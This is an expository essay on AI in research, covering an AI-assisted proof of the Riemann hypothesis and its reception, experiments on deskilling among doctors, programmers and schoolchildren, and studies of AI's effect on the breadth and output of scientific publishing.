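There are two longer expositions, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent mathematician has yet reviewed either in full. Their readers depend on AI in a way that readers of the Lean proof do not, because Lean checks only the formal proof and an AI can still describe a correct proof incorrectly in English. The theorem would still be true, but readers would have a false idea of why, which is an illusion of understanding.

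The shortest account is *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a note by Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley. It is six pages long and appeared on 2 December, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Holtz starts with a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies the sample at $j^4$ by $4j^3$, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that the samples stand in for all the numbers between them. She then proves that if the average of these samples stays below a certain bound, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a zero off the critical line would cause upward swings large enough to exceed that bound.

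Holtz relies on the Lean proof to show that the average stays below the ceiling. The Lean proof needs the long chains of theta lifts for this step. Her readers can therefore understand why the hypothesis follows from the inequality, but they still have to rely on Lean for the inequality itself. Holtz wrote the paper with help from ChatGPT, which matters less here than it does for the long expositions because a specialist can check six pages of argument in an afternoon.

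The August result gives some reason to expect that people will come to understand the proof of the full hypothesis. By November, Ye had used older papers by Enrico Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu to find a new proof that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line. Ye asks whether mathematicians could have combined the methods of those papers 26 years before Claude. If so, Claude found something that specialists could have understood but had overlooked. But the proof of the full hypothesis is much longer, and people may not come to understand it in the same way.

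On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to another family of zeta functions. The extension passes Lean's check, but it assumes three outside theorems without proving them, and somebody still has to check that their formal versions match the published ones. Being able to extend a result is normally a sign that a person understands it. But Axiom Math extended this one nine days after its release, when no one could yet explain all of it, so further extensions will not by themselves show that people understand the proof.

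### The other proof

Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on the same problem without AI for almost twelve years. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he began in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford and planned to spend another year on his manuscript with his former supervisor, Brian Conrad. Masullo wanted to prove the hypothesis for a larger family of functions than Alpöge had. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft online. Conrad explained that if they said nothing, people would believe that human creativity needs AI.

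About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy could work. The draft also has a gap on page 522, where Masullo, its author, left a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros are.

Masullo chose every step of his argument himself, so readers can ask him why he took a particular step and expect an answer, but they do not know whether the argument works. They know that Alpöge's proof works, although nobody can explain the reasons for some of its steps. A mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in her own research should rely on Alpöge's proof. If she is looking for new ideas, she may still learn something from Masullo's argument, even if it fails.

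The AI models that found the problems helped Masullo roughly as a critical colleague would. They worked much faster than the specialists he had planned to consult, and he can still repair the argument in his own way.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that the result was probably the biggest thing that had ever happened in mathematics. He did not think any human had been close to finding the proof, though he expected simpler proofs to follow. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said that no human yet fully understands it.

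Both reactions make sense because mathematicians wanted two different things from a proof. Hundreds of papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version. Many of those results are now established, whether or not anyone understands the proof. But many mathematicians valued the problem mainly for what they expected to learn by solving it. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution seems to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told *Scientific American* that a proof that is both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics. The new ideas may well be in Alpöge's files, but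 other mathematicians cannot use them until somebody has worked them out.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further and denies that the AI's proof is mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a fine achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. The comparison works for people who do mathematics for the sake of finding proofs, but less well for those who need the theorem, since nobody's research depends on a mountaineer having reached the summit. Alpöge also had to find part of the route to the proof, unlike a helicopter passenger.

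Nestor Guillen of New York University welcomes Alpöge's account of his work with Claude. He thinks it shows AI working "more like a tool", and he praises Alpöge for admitting that he did not yet fully understand the proof. The admission helps readers see that the theorem has been verified but is not yet fully understood. Rules for labelling results could require authors to disclose when this is the case.

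The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Under those rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete, readable account. The two-year wait is largely meant to let experts find mistakes, which is much less important now that Lean has checked the proof. The wait could still give mathematicians time to find out what the proof contains, and a readable account would help them more than the Lean files.

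The proof also affects how universities justify employing mathematicians. The mathematician Hannah Fry asks how anyone will justify funding a mathematics department if AI can advance knowledge faster and more cheaply, and worries that pure mathematics could become a recreation. *The Post* argues instead that AI has made mathematical expertise more valuable and will require more training, because producing proofs was never the whole job. Events since 20 November support *The Post* on what the work now requires. Alpöge needed years of number theory to point Claude in the right direction, and Rubinstein and Holtz needed number theory to pick out the main argument from the code.

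But all three learned their number theory before an AI could do it for them. A doctoral student usually learns by spending months on a modest unsolved problem, and OpenAI's October release may have used up hundreds of these in one day. Universities could instead ask students to explain, shorten or generalise proofs that an AI has found. Mathematicians clearly need this demanding work, but nobody yet knows whether a student who has never found a proof of her own can learn to do it well.

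## Losing skills, or never gaining them: what the experiments show

A mathematician who lets an AI find all her proofs may get out of practice, but a student who does the same may never learn to find one. Testing whether experts lose a skill requires measuring how well they work unaided before and after they start using AI, while testing whether beginners fail to learn one requires comparing people who learned with and without AI. The main evidence on experts comes from studies of doctors, and the best experiments on learning were done with programmers and schoolchildren.

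### Doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths in the same video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

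In the three months before they began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure was 145 of the 648 patients they examined with the AI switched off (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

This study is a non-randomised comparison of patients seen before and after the AI arrived. Readers can easily mistake it for a randomised experiment because the centres were also taking part in one, in which each centre, once it had the AI, switched it on or off at random by date. That determined which of the later patients had AI help, but not which patients came before the AI and which came after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, correctly describes the study as non-randomised and found no other direct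 evidence of deskilling.

Something else that changed that winter could therefore explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for known differences between patients, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

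The drop was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women did about a quarter of the later examinations that were performed without AI, but account for roughly two thirds of the missing detections. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

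It is unclear what the drop meant for patients. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than without it in the same months but less than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, a trial that compares the two kinds of day will exaggerate how much the AI helps.

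### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when doctors stop using it altogether. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across. An odds ratio of 1 in the last column would mean that the rate after doctors gave up AI was the same as before they had it.

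| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. The intervals don't rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors also gained practice during the study, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

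Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop might have disappeared once the doctors stopped using AI. In that case, the doctors had become less attentive rather than less skilled. In an eye-tracking experiment that both teams cite, doctors moved their eyes less when an AI was helping them, which supports this explanation. The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian count left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so both results are consistent with doctors overlooking only small growths.

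Even a temporary lapse matters if the doctor's job is to catch what the AI misses, because she would be least attentive in the months when she relied on it. But a lapse is easier to correct than never having learned the skill. A trainee who has always had the AI on may lack the skills that a doctor with 27 years of practice can return to when it is off.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave two tasks to 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran, then a program that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. The other half had only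 documentation and web search.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to work, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas, could read code that used it, and could find errors. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow, says participants knew a quiz was coming but were encouraged to work as fast as possible.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would have done better than about 77% of those with it. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI did not save much time. Engineer's Codex gives median times of about 19.5 minutes with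 AI and 23 without, a difference that could be chance. Some participants spent over 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own. This gap is worrying because a programmer who delegates her code to an AI needs to be able to find its mistakes.

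Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 min |
| Handed over the whole task | 39% | 19.5 min |
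| Did some of the work, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked the AI about concepts, or for explanations along with code, scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who handed over the whole task finished a few minutes sooner but learned much less. Those who kept asking the AI to fix errors were the slowest and scored lowest.

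InfoQ (2026) calls the difference between these patterns a "stark divide", but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two main groups. Each score is an average over a handful of people. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) lists these patterns as observed rather than randomised. Someone who is curious about how a library works may ask more questions and also do better on a quiz, whatever the AI tells her. Testing whether asking for explanations protects learning would require assigning people to do it.

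### Pupils with answers and pupils with hints

An experiment in a Turkish high school comes closer to this because it randomized the kind of AI help pupils got. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning, so it gave hints instead of simply solving the problem. A third group had only their textbooks and notes.

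PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in the experiment in the autumn of 2023. Their four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session they practised with the help given to their group, and later they worked without AI.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. Once they had to work alone, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, a harm that GPT Tutor's hints largely removed. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the GPT Base pupils had used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

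This 17% is a relative drop, as from 60 marks to about 50, while the programmers' gap was 17 percentage points, so the two effects are not the same size. The nearly 1,000 pupils all attended one school. Pupils in the same class also share a teacher and tend to do similarly well or badly, so the estimates are less certain than they would be if each pupil's results were independent.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that the design of the help matters. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tutors were working. She would also have expected too much of GPT Tutor, whose pupils more than doubled their practice scores but at best roughly kept up with the textbook group when they worked alone. Designers of Socratic systems for researchers would have to show whether their questions teach something extra or only avoid harm.

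### What is known about researchers

No published experiment appears to have measured whether AI leaves working scientists or doctoral students less able to do research without it. Emami and colleagues share Jedlička's worry about junior researchers, but part of their evidence is Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* that agents could take over the early stages of research, where students gain expertise by struggling. A generation might then be able to operate the tools of science but not to question them. Salatino and colleagues support this with reasoning rather than data, and they call their account of the risks intentionally exaggerated.

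Few of the people who build such systems seem to be studying deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject, even though there were about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and psychologists and education researchers publish elsewhere. But many of the researchers who could run an experiment on doctoral students in machine learning go to these conferences.

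Universities cannot settle the question from marks either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

For now, we have to infer the effects on scientists from studies of other people. The programmers are the closest match, because many scientists write code and have to learn new libraries as they go. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been programming for at least seven years, so the results may also apply to an experienced researcher who picks up an unfamiliar method. Shen and Tamkin also cite Wiles and colleagues, who found that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but no longer could when they lost access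 to it. A biologist who has an AI run a statistical analysis she has never learned is in much the same position.

However, the programmers had about half an hour and no reason to care about Trio afterwards. A doctoral student works on a problem for years and must defend the result before examiners, which gives her good reasons to ask the AI for explanations. But she may also have a supervisor who wants the figure by Friday, which gives her a reason to skip them. Nobody has measured which of these pressures usually has the stronger effect.

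The colonoscopy results apply best to scientists who search through images, such as a microscopist looking for damaged cells while an AI marks the likely ones. This is repetitive work that depends on attention. The results are much less informative about designing an experiment or noticing that a theory makes no sense. The Turkish pupils were solving set problems with known answers, which is how students learn in their first courses but not how they learn to choose a research question.

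The effects may also change over time. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note that most studies of AI and thinking are short or only show correlations, and that none establishes a lasting decline after people stop using AI. In one of the longer experiments they describe, Kosmyna and colleagues followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay sessions over four months. People who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting their own essays immediately afterwards. This shows that they paid less attention to the text, but not that they became worse writers.

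A researcher stands to lose the expertise needed to catch an AI's mistakes. In a case that Emami and colleagues describe, a specialist in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem that had been waiting for some time. Gemini planned the paper and expanded the proofs, but the specialist noticed that it had left out relevant earlier work and made a false assumption in an intermediate result. Emami and colleagues think that someone without this expertise would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper.

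### The calculator comparison

Science has dropped many skills without obvious harm. Scientists once multiplied large numbers with tables of logarithms, and few could now. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which took over the raw calculations and freed accountants to look for better tax and bookkeeping strategies. If AI is like this, a doctoral student will not need to know how to debug a program.

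Whether the comparison holds depends on who still has the skill and whether anyone could notice the tool's errors. A calculator does well on both counts. Suppose a student wants to multiply 412 by 38 but types 41.2 by mistake, and the screen shows 1,565.6. If she knows that 400 times 40 is 16,000, she will see that the answer is wrong, even if she has forgotten how to do long multiplication. Many other people can still do the multiplication on paper, and the engineers who designed the calculator know how it multiplies.

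Now suppose an AI analyses the biologist's comparison of two batches of serum. She has three flasks for each serum and has counted the cells in each flask four times. The AI treats the twelve counts for each serum as coming from twelve separate flasks. If repeated counts of the same flask hardly differ, the standard error will be half what it should be, because $\sqrt{12/3} = 2$. A difference between the serums that could easily be due to chance may then look convincing.

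The program runs without an error message and the graph looks normal. To notice the mistake, the biologist has to know why four counts of one flask are not as good as four flasks, and people usually learn this by analysing experiments themselves. Checking this analysis takes much the same skill as doing it, unlike checking a calculator's answer, which takes less skill than doing the multiplication.

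At present, somebody else could catch the mistake, because most universities employ statisticians and many older biologists learned to analyse their own data. Her ignorance does little damage as long as one of them reads the analysis before she publishes. But if everyone in her generation delegates this work, each year fewer people will be able to catch such mistakes, and there will be no sudden change that might prompt anyone to act.

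A second AI may well spot the error with the flasks, and if tests showed that it reliably caught errors of this kind, the biologist would have less need to learn about them. But somebody would still have to do the testing, as with Ortmann's conditions for relying on any AI, so the skill could become rarer but not disappear.

Lacking some of the skills in the three experiments matters more than lacking others. Pupils need algebra for whatever they study next, so not being able to solve an equation is a serious loss for them, even though plenty of adults can do it. A programmer who never masters Trio can ask someone who has, and she will notice if her program crashes. But she may not notice if it silently skips some of the records, and in a small laboratory she may be the only person who reads the code.

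Errors in colonoscopy are particularly hard to see. If the doctor and the AI both miss an adenoma, nothing happens that day, but the patient may develop cancer years later. An expert commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre said that some people might not care about doctors' skills if AI helps find more cancers, while others might worry that an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. The worry is stronger here because the Polish doctors did not find more adenomas with AI than they had before they started using it.

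Doctors have begun to see the skill as one they must deliberately maintain. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers what doctors should be able to do before they adopt AI and how they should stay competent afterwards.

The Polish centres could detect a drop in doctors' unaided performance only because they still did some examinations without AI and recorded what they found. A laboratory could similarly have each researcher analyse one data set a month without AI, then compare the analysis with the AI's. When the two disagree, a doctoral student would learn a good deal by working out which is right.

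## More papers on fewer topics: AI's effect on scientific communities

A laboratory can check whether its own members are losing skills, but no laboratory decides what a whole field studies. If a thousand laboratories each adopt the same AI tool for good reasons, they may abandon questions that none of them meant to drop. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of this early on in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), fearing that AI could bring about a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

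### Four roles and three illusions

Messeri and Crockett read what scientists had written about their hopes for AI and sorted these hopes into four roles.

| Role | Stage of research | What scientists hope it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Designing a study | Read the literature and suggest hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Collecting data | Generate data in place of measurements or human participants |
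| Quant | Analysing data | Find patterns in data too large or complex for people |
| Arbiter | Reviewing | Judge papers and predict which findings will hold up |

Co-Scientist is an oracle in this scheme, and the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer is an arbiter. Using AI in one role creates demand for it in the others. Surrogates produce more data than people can analyse without a quant, and the resulting papers need arbiters to judge them and oracles to summarise them.

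Scientists who trust these tools as partners are prone to illusions of understanding. One is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, though nobody had explained it to them. In another, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they themselves knew. A biologist whose model predicts with 97% accuracy which cells will die may likewise feel she understands cell death, even if the model relies on something that plays no part in causing it.

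The other two illusions affect whole communities. Under the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. Under the *illusion of objectivity*, they think an AI has no point of view, or represents everyone's, although it reflects its developers and training data.

A field can narrow in this way even if every tool is accurate. Suppose an AI could perfectly predict how any bacterium would respond to any antibiotic. Laboratory groups that study resistance would publish faster, win more grants and train more students. Groups that interview doctors about why they prescribe unnecessary antibiotics would gain nothing from the tool, and some of their members would change subject. Every published result could be correct, yet the field would learn less about unnecessary prescribing, which is one cause of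 resistance. Messeri and Crockett call this a "monoculture of knowing", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. They point to a precedent in social science, where questionnaires became more common than observations of behaviour once researchers could easily run studies online.

They also warn of a "monoculture of knowers", in which a few AI systems replace people with different training and experience. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett adds that an error in a model used across many fields could affect all of them.

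Messeri and Crockett expect these risks to outlast today's models and think more convincing tools could make them worse. They are right that accuracy does not determine which questions people ask. But they grant that scientists have always rushed to exploit new techniques. Their argument that AI is more dangerous therefore depends on how many stages of research it enters, and in 2024 that argument was a prediction rather than a measured result.

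Crockett has since argued that psychologists had already narrowed what they study before anyone proposed AI surrogates, and that this makes the surrogates look more adequate than they are. Ross (2026), in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*, reports a talk from Crockett's joint project with Messeri about psychology experiments run on computers. Crockett describes these experiments as decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied, or "DEAD". In one, a participant receives $10 and decides whether to share it with an anonymous stranger. An AI may predict such choices very accurately, but people also show generosity by looking after a sick neighbour, which the experiment does not measure.

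In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), Crockett wants researchers to question the "uncritical embrace" of AI and to develop a social science in which automation serves them.

### Measuring the breadth of 41 million papers

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for a narrowing of research topics in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The study, which *Nature* published in 2026, covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but not computer science or mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

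Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. To test it, three experts independently labelled each of 1,320 papers. The experts almost always agreed with one another, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 would mean that it missed no AI papers and wrongly flagged no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many used older techniques for sorting data or recognising images, though language models were also among the common methods. A paper would count as not using AI if a scientist got the idea for it from ChatGPT and did not mention this.

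On average, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. But much of the gap in papers and citations seems to reflect which scientists take up AI. Hao and colleagues also compared people who adopted it in their third year with people who had similar earlier records but never adopted it. By their tenth year, the adopters were publishing only 9.6% more papers and receiving 24% more citations.

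AI papers also had fewer junior scientists on their teams, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 for other papers. If AI is replacing them, fewer beginners will get the practice they need to become experts.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is the distance from their average position $c$ to the paper farthest from it:

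$$KE = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$. Suppose instead that all topics lay on a single line from 0 to 10 and each batch had five papers.

| Batch | Positions of the papers | Average | Knowledge extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 |

Batch B has half the extent of batch A. Batch C has as large an extent as A, although four of its five papers are on the same topic, because extent depends entirely on the farthest paper. A larger batch is more likely to include an unusually distant paper, and there are far more papers without AI than with it. Hao and colleagues therefore drew equal samples of 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random in each field, and repeated this 1,000 times. They also calculated entropy, which is low when papers are concentrated in a few topics, as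 in batch C. AI papers had a smaller extent and lower entropy than other papers in all six fields. Across science, their median extent was 4.63% smaller.

The abstract describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%, and Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* repeats the claim. But the 4.63% comes from comparing equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, and adding a group of similar papers to the literature does not remove any topic from the rest. Science as a whole narrows only if the researchers who used AI would otherwise have studied more varied questions. A shared technique may also make papers look alike. A thousand papers that used electron microscopes, for example, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than a thousand chosen at random.

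Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same study cite each other. If five papers cite a study, they form ten pairs. If one paper cites the other in three of those pairs, the study's "follow-on engagement" is 30%. This measure was 22% lower for AI studies. Hao and colleagues describe the papers that cluster around popular AI work as "lonely crowds", in which researchers duplicate one another's work without noticing.

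Another of their results suggests a less worrying explanation. Papers that cited an AI study covered a slightly wider range of topics than papers that cited other studies. A chemist and a geologist who use the same image classifier have little reason to cite each other. The evidence of duplication is that the most similar pairs of papers that did not cite each other were much more alike than the most similar pairs that did. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so an unusually similar pair was more likely to occur among them.

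### Does AI cause the narrowing?

AI is most common where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues used the frequency of words like "dataset" in a topic's papers as a rough measure of how much data the topic has. The correlation between this measure and the share of papers using AI rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 in the most recent period. A topic's use of AI was almost unrelated to how often scientists had cited its other papers or how much priority funders gave to AI research on it.

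This pattern could arise in two ways. Suppose a hundred geologists study earthquakes, which sensors record constantly, and another hundred study how the first continents formed, for which little evidence survives. If only the earthquake researchers adopt AI, the AI papers will cover fewer topics than the others, but geology will be as broad as before. If thirty of those who study the continents then switch to earthquakes because AI helps careers there, geology will have narrowed, partly because of AI. Comparing AI papers with other papers could give much the same result in both cases.

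Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten tiers by how much data they had, and AI papers covered less ground than other papers in every tier, so differences in data between topics do not fully explain the gap. To learn whether any scientists changed subject, researchers would have to follow the same scientists before and after they adopted AI and see which questions they dropped. Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

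Incentives may matter more than AI tools. A neuroscientist writing in Persuasion blames a system that judges scientists by their publications and grants, when around 10% of grant applications succeed. Scientists under this pressure choose safe projects, and AI helps them finish more of those. If that is right, science would still be too cautious even without AI.

Funders may now be adding to the pressure. Aiken (2026) notes that money is flowing to AI-driven research while funding for other research is under threat. Hao and colleagues found little connection between funding and AI use across topics, but most of their data predate the current enthusiasm for AI. Crockett suggested to Scientific American that funders might have to protect money for research that AI cannot help with. This seems sensible even though the cause is uncertain, because the geologists who study the continents may need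 the support whether or not AI is drawing them to other topics.

### The same advice for everyone

Chatbots could also narrow science by giving many scientists similar ideas. James Evans, who also worked on the study of 41 million papers, reports a survey in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026). In it, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without extended reasoning produced a "hivemind" of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. Human scientists were readier to propose null hypotheses, such as that a drug has no effect, than the models, none of which did so spontaneously.

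Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, null claims became much rarer and the range of ideas narrowed. The timing is consistent with the survey, but timing alone cannot show that ChatGPT caused these changes. Reasoning models performed better, which is also a reason to expect less uniform advice in future. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on how serious the risk of monoculture is.

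*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to suggest when identical advice does harm. It represents a research strategy as $N$ yes-or-no decisions, where the value of each depends on $K$ of the others. For example, the best software for analysing tissue images may depend on how thickly a laboratory slices its samples. When $K$ is large, a team can reach a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a very different one would be better. Simulated teams try changes within their own expertise, copy successful neighbours or ask an AI, which can advise on only some of the decisions.

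An AI that recommended the same practices to everyone helped only when the decisions it advised on were largely separable from the rest and scientists relied on it only moderately. Otherwise the teams settled on similar strategies too early and did worse in the long run. When the AI chose at random among several good recommendations, it helped only if the problem could be divided in the same way. Advice tailored to each team helped in many more situations.

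These results come from simulated teams, but they fit the experience of Anna Pertl, who got a different outcome from Co-Scientist once her request included how much time and money she had. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that tailored advice requires laboratories to record details that usually go unwritten, such as the thickness of the slices, so that an AI can take them into account.

### More papers, from more people

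Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in its versions with those people had used. An author counted as an AI user from their first abstract that looked AI-assisted. The researchers then compared these authors with similar scientists who showed no sign of using AI.

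AI users increased their output by 36% in an archive that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences. AI may not have caused all of this increase, since scientists with several papers to finish have more reason to start using a chatbot. Some of the apparent non-users will also have used AI. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) tested four detectors on 100 abstracts that ChatGPT had polished. The most sensitive one flagged 23 of them, but also 18 of 100 original abstracts.

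The gains were largest for people who probably do not write in their first language. Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% more papers in the physics and mathematics archive, and about 89% more in each of the other two. For scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 24% to 46%. Names are a crude guide to first language, but this is the pattern we would expect if AI mainly saves people the work of writing in English. A biologist in Seoul who used to spend a month wording a paper can spend most of that time on another experiment, and her results reach other scientists sooner.

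Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI were less likely to leave research, but the difference was much smaller in Africa and South America than in North America and the Asia-Pacific region. It was also smaller for women than for men.

AI users also seem to read more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users were 12% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were four to five months newer on average and slightly less famous. This is evidence against the fear that AI would send everyone to the same well-known papers. The finding is compatible with the contraction Evans reports, because scientists can draw on more varied sources and still ask similar questions.

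### Judging papers when good prose is cheap

Reviewers have often treated sophisticated writing as a rough sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by measuring sentence and word length in each abstract and checking whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

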